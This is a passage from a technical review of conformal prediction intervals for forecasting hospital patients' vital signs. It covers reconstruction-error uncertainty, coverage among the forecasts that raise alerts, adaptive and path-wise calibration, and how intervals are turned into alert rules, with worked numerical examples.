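|y − ŷ| / u

The value at the conformal rank is again q, and the interval for a new patient is ŷ ± q × u. The estimate u can come from an ensemble, a Gaussian process or any other source.

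Suppose q is 2 and two patients both have a forecast systolic pressure of 168 mmHg. If u is 3 for the first patient, the interval is 168 ± 6, or 162 to 174 mmHg. If u is 14.5 for the second, the interval is 168 ± 29, or 139 to 197 mmHg. These are the two intervals from the first example, and they differ only because u differs.

The overall guarantee holds even if u is worthless, because the ranking step corrects for whatever numbers go into it. If u were a random number, 95% of the intervals would still contain the outcome, but some patients would get narrow intervals and others wide ones for no reason, so the intervals would be no use for comparing patients. Angelopoulos and Bates likewise note that the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the result depends on the score that the modeller chooses to rank.

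To get intervals of variable width, modellers often prefer to combine conformal prediction with quantile regression. For each calibration case, they record how far the measured value fell outside the predicted limits, using a negative number if it fell inside. They then move both limits outward by the recorded distance at the conformal rank, or inward if it is negative. In one of Bench and colleagues' networks, this step raised coverage of systolic pressure from 93.6% to 95.3% in patients who were also in the training data. It mostly lowered coverage in patients who were not.

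### Reconstruction error as a measure of uncertainty

Wang and colleagues get their uncertainty estimate from a second network, called a decoder. The early layers of their forecasting network turn the patient's recent readings into internal numbers called features, and the later layers turn the features into a forecast. After training this network, they leave it unchanged and train the decoder to rebuild the original readings from the features. The sum of the absolute differences between the real and rebuilt readings is the reconstruction uncertainty estimate, or RUE.

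For example, a patient may have a systolic pressure of 150 mmHg and a pulse of 130. If the decoder returns a pressure of 149 and a pulse of 96, it has rebuilt the pressure well and the pulse badly. A likely reason is that few training patients had this combination of readings. The method assumes that the forecasting network also forecasts badly for patients unlike those it was trained on, so that a high reconstruction error indicates a high forecast error.

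Wang and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 by training a network to predict a noisy sine wave for inputs from 0 to 20, then giving it inputs from −10 to 30. RUE was low inside the training range and rose steadily outside it. But when they added more noise to the wave, RUE followed the prediction error less closely. This is a serious problem for vital signs, because a patient with a common condition and blood pressure that varies widely may resemble the training data, and so get a low RUE, even though the next reading is hard to predict.

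RUE can also be high for a reason unrelated to the forecast. The network's early layers discard details it doesn't need, and the decoder can't restore them. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction* (Xu, Wang and Fan, 2026) reports this problem in a network that detects glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Reconstruction errors were often largest around blood vessels, which are hard to redraw but matter little to the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues attached decoders at two depths of the network and compared their outputs. On the hardest of four sets of unfamiliar images, this raised the score for telling them from familiar ones only from 0.86 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They left numerical forecasts to future work.

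RUE is quick to compute because it needs only one pass through the networks, whereas dropout needs several. Wang and colleagues also value RUE because a hospital can compute it before the outcome is known. This is less of an advantage for vital signs than for a diagnosis, because the monitor shows the true value within minutes or hours. Turning RUE into an interval requires past forecast errors in any case.

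### From reconstruction error to width

A single sum can hide a large error in one vital sign among small errors in the rest. Wang and colleagues therefore keep a separate reconstruction error for each input and offer two ways to turn these errors into an interval. Both methods use a validation set, a group of cases kept out of training, for which the reconstruction and forecast errors are known.

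One way is a Gaussian copula, a model of how several quantities vary together that leaves each one's own distribution as it is. The calculation works as follows:

1. Replace each error in the validation set with its percentile, and convert the percentile to the matching value on a standard bell curve. An error at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
2. Fit a joint bell-shaped distribution to the converted reconstruction errors and forecast errors.
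3. For a new patient, convert the reconstruction errors in the same way and use the joint distribution to find the 95th percentile of the converted forecast error.
4. Convert that value back to a percentile, and look up the forecast error at that percentile in the validation set. This error is the distance from the forecast to either end of the interval.

Suppose there is only one input, and its converted reconstruction error has a correlation of 0.5 with the converted forecast error. A new patient at the 97.5th percentile for reconstruction error has a converted value of 1.96. The converted forecast error then has a mean of 0.5 × 1.96 = 0.98 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87, so its 95th percentile is 0.98 + 1.645 × 0.87 ≈ 2.4. On a bell curve, 2.4 is at about the 99th percentile, so the interval for this unfamiliar patient extends to the 99th-percentile forecast error. For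 a patient at the 2.5th percentile, the interval is much narrower and extends only to the 67th-percentile error.

The other way uses the k nearest neighbours, the k validation cases whose lists of reconstruction errors are most like the new patient's. The conformal rank then applies only to the forecast errors of those cases. Wang and colleagues normally set k to the square root of the number of validation cases. For the 8,765 cases in their MIMIC data, k is 94, and the width comes from the 91st smallest forecast error.

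PhysioNet had only 1,244 validation cases, so the rule would give a k of 35. The rank would also be 35, so the width would always be the largest of the 35 errors. Wang and colleagues instead used 80 neighbours, which gives a rank of 77. But 80 neighbours make up more than 6% of the validation set, compared with about 1% in MIMIC, so they resemble the new patient less closely.

Neither the nearest-neighbour method nor the copula can produce an interval wider than the largest validation error allows. The 2023 manuscript acknowledges this limit for the nearest-neighbour method. Its parametric method had no such limit because it fitted a bell curve directly to the errors, but the copula has one because its final step looks up the width among past errors. For an extremely unfamiliar patient, the interval therefore stops widening just when the forecast is least reliable. Normalised conformal prediction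 has no such limit, since the width keeps growing with u.

### How Wang and colleagues tested the intervals

The experiment used only 57 of the 121 MIMIC patients because the others lacked at least one of the six required vital signs: systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. Wang and colleagues assigned 70% of the patients to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing, so the 8,765 validation cases came from only about six people. The network forecast all six signs one, two and three minutes ahead.

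The PhysioNet data had hourly measurements of the three pressures, heart rate and urine output. The network forecast them one, two and three hours ahead, and the test set had 12,253 cases. Wang and colleagues dropped rows with missing values from both collections, so the results don't show how the intervals behave when a reading is missing.

They compared their two methods with six others. All six used normalised conformal prediction and differed only in the source of u:

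- RUE, summed into a single number.
- Monte Carlo dropout, with 20% of units off and ten predictions per case.
- A sparse Gaussian process, a faster approximation that could handle the full training set.
- Infer-Noise, which adds random noise inside a trained network and measures how much the forecast changes.
- A Bayesian neural network, whose internal weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers.
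- Deep evidential regression, in which the network outputs the parameters of a distribution from which both the forecast and its uncertainty follow.

The study leaves three obvious methods out of its comparison: plain split conformal prediction, deep ensembles, and quantile regression with a conformal correction. Without a constant-width method, it can't show how much is gained by letting the interval width vary.

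Wang and colleagues scored the intervals on coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them, and on width. The coverage penalty is (0.951 − coverage)², so it penalizes intervals that contain too many outcomes as well as those that contain too few. Width is the average distance between the two limits, divided by the range of the vital sign. A combined score, where lower is better, adds the width, 1,000 times the coverage penalty, and the average distance by which missed outcomes fell outside the interval, also divided by the range.

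The factor of 1,000 makes coverage dominate the score. The penalty adds 0.001 at 95% coverage but 0.44 at 93%, as much as widening every interval by 44% of the vital sign's range. Much narrower intervals with 93% coverage would therefore almost never score better, though a hospital might reasonably prefer them.

### Results on the two datasets

On MIMIC, the copula and nearest-neighbour methods had the best combined scores. Their coverage was closest to the target, but their intervals were slightly wider. The copula did worst at two minutes, where the errors were furthest from a joint normal distribution. On PhysioNet, the copula had the best combined score and the narrowest intervals, with summed RUE close behind. The nearest-neighbour method had poorer coverage there. In one PhysioNet patient, the interval from summed RUE missed a drop in systolic pressure that both new methods covered.

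Wang and colleagues suggest three reasons the better method depends on the data: how large the validation set is, how closely the errors follow a bell curve, and whether readings come every minute or every hour. Each is plausible, but the two datasets differ in all three, so the experiment can't show which one matters.

They also measured how closely each uncertainty estimate tracked the actual error of the forecast. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

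| Source of uncertainty estimate | MIMIC, 1 minute | MIMIC, 3 minutes | PhysioNet, 1 hour | PhysioNet, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUE | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Deep evidential regression | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Sparse Gaussian process | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Infer-Noise | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

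RUE has the highest correlation in every column, which is the study's best evidence for it. Even a perfect estimate would score below 1, because a very uncertain forecast can still turn out to be right by luck. But 0.23 is low, and that is the correlation at three hours, the longest horizon tested and the most useful for an early warning. At that horizon, RUE accounts for only about 5% of the variation in error size. A difference in interval width between two patients would then be weak evidence that one forecast is more reliable than the other.

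The size of the improvement in coverage and width is harder to judge, because Wang and colleagues present these results as heatmaps, with each measure rescaled at each horizon so that the best method scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Coverage penalties from methods at 95.0%, 94.8% and 94.5% could therefore span the same colours as those from methods at 95%, 85% and 70%. The heatmaps show which method did best, but not whether the difference would matter on a ward.

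The 2023 manuscript gives percentages for earlier versions of both methods, tested on the same 57 patients. With the full training set, the nearest-neighbour intervals contained 89% to 90% of readings, although their stated level was 95%. Their average width was 7% to 9% of the vital sign's range. The parametric intervals contained 95% to 96% of readings but were wider, at 12% to 15% of the range.

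Which method is better depends on how the modeller weighs coverage against width. In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared networks trained on ten patients and judged that the nearest-neighbour method had the best overall balance. For forecasts one minute ahead, it had 85.5% coverage and a width of 7.4%, compared with 91.2% and 11.1% for the parametric method. The combined score from 2025 would instead rank the parametric method first, with a score of about 1.7 against about 9.3 for the nearest-neighbour method.

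The new methods also lose some of the protection of conformal prediction. The copula's coverage depends on how well a joint bell-shaped distribution describes the errors, and no proof guarantees 95% coverage for a validation set of a given size. The nearest-neighbour method applies the conformal rank only to cases chosen for their similarity to the new patient, and the standard proof does not cover this selection. For all the methods in the study, including the six rivals, Wang and colleagues used the validation set both to tune the networks and to measure their errors, so the measured errors may be slightly smaller than those on new patients.

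Finally, the study doesn't test alerts, only the intervals. It sets no clinical limit and counts every reading equally, whether the systolic pressure is 120 mmHg or 165 mmHg. An alert system would act only on forecasts near or beyond the limit, which are a small share of the total. Intervals that contain 95% of all readings could contain a much smaller share of the readings that follow those forecasts.

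## Whether the stated coverage holds for the forecasts that raise alerts

Suppose a ward's software makes 10,000 forecasts with 95% intervals, and 500 of the intervals miss the measured value, as expected. If 200 of the forecasts raise alerts and 100 of those miss, coverage among the alerts is 50%. The other 9,800 forecasts have 400 misses, a coverage of 95.9%. Nurses see only the 200 alerts, so the stated 95% is badly wrong for them, even though coverage across all the forecasts is 95%.

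Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is the average over all forecasts, so coverage can be lower among the forecasts that raise alerts. With 95% intervals, if a share s of forecasts raises alerts, the miss rate among them can be as high as 5% divided by s. That is 10% if half of all forecasts raise alerts, and 100% if one in twenty does.

An alert can be correct even when the measured value falls outside the prediction interval. If the interval runs from 162 to 174 mmHg and the pressure is 180, the value is outside the interval but still above the limit of 160. If the system raises an alert only when the whole interval is above the limit, every false alert has a measured value outside its interval. With 95% coverage among those alerts, at most 5% of them would be false.

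Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show how far coverage can fall among selected predictions. Only 3% of the molecules in their data were active against an HIV target. They built conformal prediction sets, which list possible answers instead of giving a range, and selected the molecules whose set contained only "active". With 90% coverage overall, about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. With 99% coverage, more than 35% were. Most of the other sets contained both answers and so could not miss the true one, which left all the misses among the selected molecules. Very wide blood-pressure intervals would have a similar effect, since they rarely miss the true value and rarely lie wholly above a limit.

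The same problem appears in hospital data. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, predicted how long patients in MIMIC-IV would stay in intensive care. They selected patients whose prediction interval was less than five days wide or, in a second test, ended below six days. The second rule resembles a low blood pressure alert that requires the whole interval to be below a limit. Under both rules, intervals with high stated coverage missed the actual length of stay more often than that coverage allows. Selection can also raise coverage, as it did for some groups of molecules in Jin and Ren's drug tests, so a hospital can't assume the direction of the error.

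The 95% coverage would hold for the forecasts that raise alerts if it held for every possible input, meaning every combination of readings and patient details that the model might receive. Jin and Ren also require that the cases be independent of each other and that the alert rule use only the inputs. But no method can guarantee such coverage for all data. Intervals of constant width would achieve it if forecast errors had the same distribution for every patient, which is unlikely given that Islam and colleagues found 27% larger errors in the most severely ill.

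### Calibrating within patient groups

A hospital can sort its calibration cases into groups, such as patients on vasopressors and patients not on them, and set the interval width separately for each group. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, guarantees average coverage within each group if new patients resemble their group's calibration patients.

Calibrating each group separately leaves fewer cases per group. If a hospital splits 1,000 independent calibration cases into ten equal groups, the standard deviation of the true coverage rises from about 0.7 to about 2 percentage points in each group.

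*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on predictions of death in hospital, using 106,488 records from 82 eICU hospitals and 58,879 patients from six units of the Boston hospital. It grouped patients by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement, then compared the worst group's coverage with the 90% target. For one model on the Boston data, the gap fell from 8.3 to 5.2 percentage points. The median reduction across six combinations of model and dataset was 1.9 points.

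Grouping patients into three bands of predicted risk left a smaller gap in five of the six combinations. This is encouraging for alerts, because an alert rule also selects patients by their predicted value. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) reports a similar result for length of stay in Swiss intensive care units, where calibrating within bins gave correct coverage both overall and at different predicted values. A ward could treat all forecasts above 160 mmHg as one group, if it had enough of them.

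### Calibrating on cases that would have raised an alert

Jin and Ren's method calibrates each alert on a reference set, the past cases that the system would have selected in the new patient's place. If the rule is "forecast above 160 mmHg", the reference set is the calibration cases with forecasts above 160. If a nurse has time for five patients and the software picks the five with the highest forecasts, the reference set is the calibration cases with forecasts above the sixth-highest forecast among current patients. If the cases are exchangeable (explained below), the resulting intervals have at least the stated coverage among selected patients.

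The reference set is small when alerts are rare. If 2% of 1,000 calibration cases would have raised an alert, the set has only 20 cases, and the largest error among them determines the width of a 95% interval.

In Jin and Ren's intensive-care tests, the method restored the stated coverage by widening the intervals. It could also split an interval into two ranges, mainly when the stated coverage was low. A wider interval may weaken the case for the alert, but the method doesn't withdraw the alert. For example, a system might select a patient because the first interval, 162 to 174 mmHg, is wholly above the limit, and then show a corrected interval of 139 to 197 mmHg.

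On a ward, the system must decide whether each forecast raises an alert before the next one arrives. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) addresses this setting. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) takes another approach, updating the interval width only when the rule selects a forecast. On a series of electricity prices, this kept the miss rate among selected forecasts close to the target, while the standard method's miss rate was far higher.

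### Limiting the share of false alerts

Jin and Candès control the alerts directly. Their method limits the false discovery rate, which for a ward is the expected share of alerts that are false. In a simple version that Jin and Ren describe, the software first gives each patient a p-value:

p = (1 + number of past cases with a forecast at least as high that did not cross the limit) / (n + 1)

Suppose n, the number of calibration cases, is 999 and a patient's forecast is 180 mmHg. If four calibration cases had forecasts of 180 or more but their blood pressure stayed at or below 160, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

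The software then sorts the p-values of all m patients on the ward and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kq/m, where q is the permitted share of false alerts. It raises alerts for the k patients with the smallest p-values. With 100 patients and q = 20%, the cut-offs are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.012, and every larger one is also above its cut-off, three patients get alerts.

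On the HIV data, this method kept the false discovery rate almost exactly at its target. But it does not limit missed events. It also limits the share of false alerts only on average over many rounds, so all three alerts in one round could be false.

The guarantee is also much weaker if the software assesses patients one at a time. With m = 1, the rule is to raise an alert when p is at most 0.2, which limits false alerts to 20% of all forecasts instead of 20% of alerts. If only 2% of patients cross the limit, the system could raise false alerts for 20% of patients and correct ones for 2%, so about nine in ten alerts would be false.

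### Why successive readings are a problem

The guarantees described so far require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Single readings from randomly chosen patients meet this condition, but successive readings from one patient do not, because they can follow a trend. For example, pressures of 120, 126, 133 and 141 mmHg rise steadily, while the same values in a random order usually would not.

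Forecast errors tend to persist. If a forecast is 15 mmHg too low at 10:00, the 10:05 forecast will probably be too low as well, so intervals tend to miss several readings in a row. On a ward of 20 patients with equal numbers of forecasts, overall coverage could be 95% even if the intervals missed every reading from one patient and none from the other 19.

One solution is to treat each patient's whole record as a single case. Then only the patients need to be exchangeable, and readings within a patient's record can depend on each other. But this makes the calibration set much smaller. Wang and colleagues' MIMIC validation set would have about six cases, too few for a finite 95% interval.

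A change of ward or equipment can make even the patients non-exchangeable. Wang and colleagues list sensor drift, a changing mix of patients and irregular sampling as common problems in bedside monitoring. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and are 50% larger on a new ward, intervals calibrated to 95% on the old ward will cover about 81% of readings on the new one.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage for a kidney-disease model fell from 97% on its original data to 22% on MIMIC patients, against a target of 90%. This was a classification task with very different patient groups, so it doesn't indicate how much coverage would change if a model were moved between similar wards, but it does show that measuring coverage can reveal a serious mismatch.

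### Adjusting the interval after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the need for exchangeability by changing the interval as results come in. Their update rule is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the working miss rate that sets the current interval's width, γ is the step size, and err(t) is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the step size in Gibbs and Candès' experiments, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.05 to 0.04525, so the next interval is wider. Each hit raises the rate by 0.00025, so 19 hits offset one miss. If the rate drops below zero, the interval includes every possible value.

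After T forecasts, the difference between the actual and target miss rates is at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

This holds for any sequence of readings, but it is useful only for long ones. If the working rate starts at 0.05, the limit is 191/T, where T is the number of forecasts. A three-day stay with hourly forecasts has only 72, which puts the limit above 100%, so the limit guarantees nothing. A limit of 5 percentage points requires 3,820 forecasts, which takes more than five months at one forecast an hour, or just under three days at one a minute.

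That limit is for the worst case, but adjustment is also slow in ordinary cases. If a patient's errors follow a bell curve and are 50% larger than those in a large calibration set, coverage starts at 81%. The method then needs an average of about 96 forecasts to raise coverage to 91%, which takes four days if they are hourly.

A larger step size speeds this up but makes the intervals unstable. With γ = 0.05, two misses in a row lower the working rate from 0.05 to below zero, and at least the next 18 intervals include every possible value. Those intervals always contain the true value, but they are too wide to help a nurse.

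A hospital could get a larger T by using one working rate for all patients. But the method guarantees coverage only on average over the stream of data, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. Many hits from stable patients could offset a run of misses in one who is deteriorating. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices, and coverage averaged over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, including during the 2008 financial crisis. A patient in hospital for a week needs the adjustment to work much sooner.

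### Coverage in recent tests

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compared eight methods on more than 3,000 series of monthly sales, with a coverage target of 90%. Five reached the target, including adaptive conformal inference. The three that fell short were EnbPI, which uses the errors of an ensemble; SPCI, which predicts the next error from recent ones; and the conformal option in statsforecast, a popular software library. Split conformal prediction with a separate calibration for each horizon gave the best balance of coverage and interval width.

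The software may explain one of these failures. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, tested 13 software packages and found that statsforecast's intervals covered only 63% to 65% of outcomes at a 90% target. By default, statsforecast uses two past errors, and even an interval as wide as the larger error covers a new outcome only two-thirds of the time. With 20 past errors, coverage was 86%, still below the target because the library omits the conformal correction for small samples. It gave no warning in either case.

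Manokhin also found that two packages, MAPIE and TorchCP, had changed adaptive conformal inference by not letting the working rate go below zero. On data that drifted over time, their intervals missed 14% to 33% of outcomes, when the target was 10%. Without this change, the miss rate was about 10%. On stable data, MAPIE's version also missed about 10%, so a hospital that tested it only on stable patients would not notice the fault.

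Well-implemented methods can come much closer to their target coverage. In one comparison in *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026), the coverage of seven methods ranged from 1.8 percentage points below the target to 0.7 above it. But these figures are averages over long series. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) notes that simulation studies have used 2,000 or 6,000 observations. Collecting 2,000 hourly readings would take 83 days. None of these results shows coverage for vital signs or for the forecasts that raise alerts.

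### Coverage over a whole forecast path

A model that forecasts the next hour in five-minute steps gives 12 intervals. If each has 95% coverage, the chance that all 12 contain the measured value is 54% if the misses are independent, and could be as low as 40%. This lower joint coverage matters if an alert warns that blood pressure will cross the limit at some point in the next hour. If the alert is about one stated time, the coverage at that time is enough.

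Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021), in *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, guarantee coverage of the whole path by dividing the permitted miss rate by the number of steps, a method called a Bonferroni correction. For 95% coverage over 12 steps, each interval may miss only 0.05/12, or 0.42%, of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, each interval is 46% wider than one built for 95% coverage at a single step. The readings within a series can depend on each other because the method treats each series as one case. With the correction, a finite interval requires at least 239 calibration series.

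They tested the method on three datasets with a target of 90%. The MIMIC-III test used daily white blood cell counts, not vital signs. The table gives the share of paths that lay wholly inside the intervals:

| Data | Steps ahead | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cell counts, MIMIC-III | 2 | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| Electrical activity of the brain | 10 | 59.4% | 96.5% |
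| Daily COVID-19 cases, UK districts | 50 | 55.5% | 89.7% |

The correction made little difference over two steps but was essential over ten. It also made the intervals wider than needed in the first two tests, where coverage was well above 90%. On the MIMIC data, a network trained with quantile regression reached 89.3% coverage with intervals about a fifth narrower. The MIMIC result is therefore weak evidence about blood-pressure forecasts of 12 or more steps.

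*Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (Pang and Margellos, 2025) reduces the excess width by using half of the calibration set to decide how much width each step needs. The other half is used to set the final intervals, which keeps the guarantee for the whole path. In four tests, the prediction regions were 14% to 17% smaller than those from the best earlier method. The hospital would need a larger calibration set because of the split.

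### What a hospital should check

The hospital should first measure coverage among alerts separately from coverage among all forecasts, and do so before staff see the alerts, because treatment in response would change the patients' vital signs. With 200 independent alerts and a true coverage of 95%, the measured coverage will usually be between 92% and 98%. Repeated alerts from the same patients make it less certain, so the hospital should also report how many patients the alerts came from.

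Each ward needs its own coverage figure. If one ward has 90% coverage and another of the same size has 100%, the combined figure is 95% and hides both errors. You and colleagues found this problem when they scored the eICU hospitals separately. The benefit of calibrating by group shrank for all three of their models, and for one it became a loss. For the other two, the benefit shrank mainly because low coverage at some hospitals had cancelled out high coverage at others in the pooled results.

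The hospital should also compare coverage across patient groups, especially the most severely ill and those with missing measurements. Coverage can also differ by forecast horizon, so good coverage at five minutes does not guarantee good coverage at an hour. If alerts refer to any time in the next hour, the hospital should count how often all the measured values in that hour stayed inside their intervals.

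Average width can also be misleading. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two doctors whose patients recover within four years in 60% of cases and within five years in 80%. One doctor tells every patient "zero to four years". The other tells a random three-quarters of patients "zero to five years" and the rest "zero years". Both have 60% coverage, and the second doctor's intervals are shorter on average (3.75 years instead of 4), but a quarter of that doctor's patients get a useless answer. A hospital can detect this problem by checking the full spread of widths and by running the same case several times to see whether the interval changes.

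The hospital should repeat these measurements regularly, and after any change of monitor, software or patient mix. A monthly figure for each ward would show a lasting fall in coverage that a yearly average could hide. Small wards may have too few alerts for a reliable monthly figure. For those wards, the hospital can use a longer rolling period, though it will then notice problems later.

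## From an interval to an alert

A system with a calibrated interval still needs a rule for when to notify staff. It could raise an alert when the point forecast crosses the clinical limit, when the whole interval lies beyond the limit, or when the exceedance probability passes an alert threshold. These rules often give different results for the same patient.

### Three alert rules

If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the probability that a vital sign will exceed an upper limit is

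Φ((forecast − limit) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the forecast error, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the running example, the interval from 162 to 174 mmHg corresponds to a σ of about 3, so the chance of a pressure above 160 is Φ(8/3), or 99.6%. The interval from 139 to 197 corresponds to a σ of about 15, and the chance is Φ(8/15), or 70%. The table adds a patient with a lower but less certain forecast:

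| Patient | Forecast (mmHg) | σ | 95% interval | Point forecast above 160? | Whole interval above 160? | Chance of exceeding 160 | Chance of exceeding 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 168 | 3 | 162–174 | Yes | Yes | 99.6% | Under 0.01% |
| B | 168 | 15 | 139–197 | Yes | No | 70% | 21% |
| C | 150 | 20 | 111–189 | No | No | 31% | 7% |

A rule based on the point forecast flags A and B alike but not C, who has almost a one-in-three chance of crossing the limit. A rule based on the whole interval flags only A. With a rule based on the exceedance probability, the hospital can set the threshold, which means weighing missed events against false alerts. A threshold of 60% flags A and B, and a threshold of 25% flags all three.

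The point and interval rules are both special cases of the exceedance rule. If the point forecast is the median, it lies above 160 exactly when the exceedance probability is above 50%. A central 95% interval leaves 2.5% of outcomes below its lower end, so when the lower end is exactly 160, the exceedance probability is 97.5%. A hospital that waits for the whole interval to lie above 160 is in effect using an alert threshold of 97.5%.

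This equivalence holds only if outcomes miss the interval equally often above and below. Split conformal prediction based on absolute errors guarantees only that about 5% of outcomes fall outside the interval, and all of those could fall below it. In that case, an interval entirely above 160 ensures only a 95% probability that the outcome exceeds 160.

The software can also estimate the probability without assuming a bell curve. With a diffusion model, it can calculate the share of simulated futures that cross the limit. With conformal prediction, it can use past errors directly. If the forecast is 168 mmHg, the pressure will be above 160 unless the forecast is at least 8 mmHg too high. If 300 of 1,000 calibration forecasts were too high by that much or more, the exceedance probability is about 70%. Dividing each error by an uncertainty estimate, as in normalised conformal prediction, lets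 this probability vary between patients with the same forecast.

An error in σ changes some probabilities more than others. If the true σ is 50% larger than the model's estimate, A's chance of exceeding 160 falls from 99.6% to 96%, B's falls from 70% to 64%, and C's rises from 31% to 37%. None of these changes would alter which alerts fire at a threshold of 50%. But A's chance of exceeding 180 rises more than a hundredfold, from 0.003% to 0.4%. Probabilities of extreme values are very sensitive to errors in σ, so a hospital should check those probabilities separately.

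The alert must also specify the time it covers. Suppose the exceedance probability is 10% at each of the 12 five-minute steps in the next hour. The chance of at least one crossing is 72% if the steps are independent, but only 10% if any future that crosses at one step crosses at all of them. Real readings fall between these two cases, so the software needs either simulated paths for the whole hour or a model trained to predict whether any crossing will occur within it.

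### What happens to patients with wide intervals

Requiring the whole interval to lie above the limit removes doubtful alerts, but it also makes the system less sensitive for patients whose forecasts are least certain. With σ = 3, the rule raises an alert when the forecast exceeds 166 mmHg. With σ = 15, the forecast must exceed 189, and with σ = 20 it must exceed 199.

Prediction intervals tend to be widest for patients unlike those in the training data, as with Wang and colleagues' method, and for the most severely ill, whose forecasts have larger errors. A rule that suppresses alerts when the interval is wide therefore tends to suppress them for unusual and unstable patients. A patient with a rare combination of readings might get no alert only because the training data included few similar cases.

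This is dangerous because the interval rule flags only patient A, who is the least likely of the three to exceed 180 mmHg. A is almost certain to exceed 160 mmHg but has practically no chance of exceeding 180, whereas B has a 21% chance. Even C, whose point forecast is below the limit, is far more likely than A to exceed 180.

The problem is worse for low blood pressure. As calculated earlier, DRIFT's eight-hour forecasts of mean arterial pressure have a 95% interval of roughly 22 mmHg on either side. If a patient's forecast is 75 mmHg, the chance of a pressure below 65 is about 18%, which might well justify a closer look. The interval rule would not trigger an alert until the forecast fell below 43 mmHg.

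With an alert threshold below 50%, the effect reverses, and greater uncertainty makes an alert more likely. At 20%, the system raises an alert when the forecast exceeds 157 mmHg if σ is 3, 147 if σ is 15 and 143 if σ is 20. This protects unstable patients, but it can also produce alerts that reflect only the model's uncertainty. According to the formula, a patient with a forecast of 120 mmHg and a σ of 50 has a 21% chance of exceeding 160. The nurse would receive a high-pressure warning about a patient with a normal forecast, when it would be more useful to know that the model can't forecast this patient's pressure.

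### A third output: "uncertain, remeasure or review"

A system could add a third output, "uncertain, remeasure or review", to "alert" and "no alert". It would give this output when the exceedance probability lies between two thresholds, such as 20% and 90%, or when the inputs are too unfamiliar or incomplete for the probability to be reliable. COMPOSER, a sepsis-warning system, similarly gives no prediction for some patients unlike those in its data.

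With these thresholds, A gets an alert, while B and C get "uncertain", as does the patient with a forecast of 120 and a σ of 50. Staff would also need to see the reason, because the right response depends on it.

If a reading is missing or implausible, the obvious response is to take another. *Evaluation of the Impact of Data Uncertainty on the Prediction* (2018) offers a rough guide to how many missing values a system can tolerate. It forecast mean arterial pressure and heart rate in 459 records from MIMIC-II, then classified the forecasts as normal or abnormal. Accuracy could still reach 90% with about a quarter of the input values missing. But when abnormal values are rare, a system can miss most of them and still have high accuracy, so a hospital would need to check sensitivity before adopting a quarter as its limit.

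If the blood pressure reading is in doubt, the nurse can check the cuff and the patient's position. The American College of Cardiology's *When Should We Treat Elevated Inpatient Blood Pressure?* (2024) describes a sequence called AIM, for assess, identify and modify. Staff first assess whether the reading is accurate, then identify reversible causes such as pain, anxiety or lack of sleep, and then compare the patient's current drugs with those taken at home. The last step can reveal that a home drug was left out. *Intensified blood pressure control during hospital admission and on discharge* (Kushnir, Barrera and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 41% of patients prescribed as-needed blood-pressure drugs were not receiving their usual home treatment in hospital.

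If the patient's pressure is simply variable, a new reading shortly before the forecast time helps by shortening the horizon, which narrows the interval. Waiting may also resolve the problem. *Management of Severe Hypertension* reports that over 40% of hospital patients with severe hypertension fell below 140/90 mmHg within three hours without treatment.

Remeasuring is less useful if the patient is unlike those in the training data, since an accurate new reading may differ from that data just as much. In that case, the output should prompt a clinician to assess the patient without relying on the forecast.

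One drawback of the third output is that it could flag more patients than a ward's staff have time to see. With σ = 15 and thresholds of 20% and 90%, every forecast between 147 and 179 mmHg would count as uncertain, and many hospital patients have pressures in that range. To reduce the workload, the software could bring forward the next routine reading instead of sending a message to the nurse's phone. None of the forecasting studies described above tested such an output with staff, so its effect on their workload and on patients is unknown.

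### Early-warning scores computed from forecasts

A forecast can also be used in an early-warning score to show staff the patient's likely score in an hour. The simplest approach is to look up the score points for each vital sign's point forecast. But the points change abruptly at the edge of a band, so a small forecast error can change the score.

Suppose the forecast heart rate is 108 beats a minute with a standard deviation of 10. On NEWS2, 108 earns one point, but a rate of 111 would earn two. If the errors follow a bell curve and monitors report whole beats, the chances are as follows:

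| Heart rate | NEWS2 points | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 51–90 | 0 | 4% |
| 91–110 | 1 | 56% |
| 111–130 | 2 | 39% |
| 131 or above | 3 | 1% |

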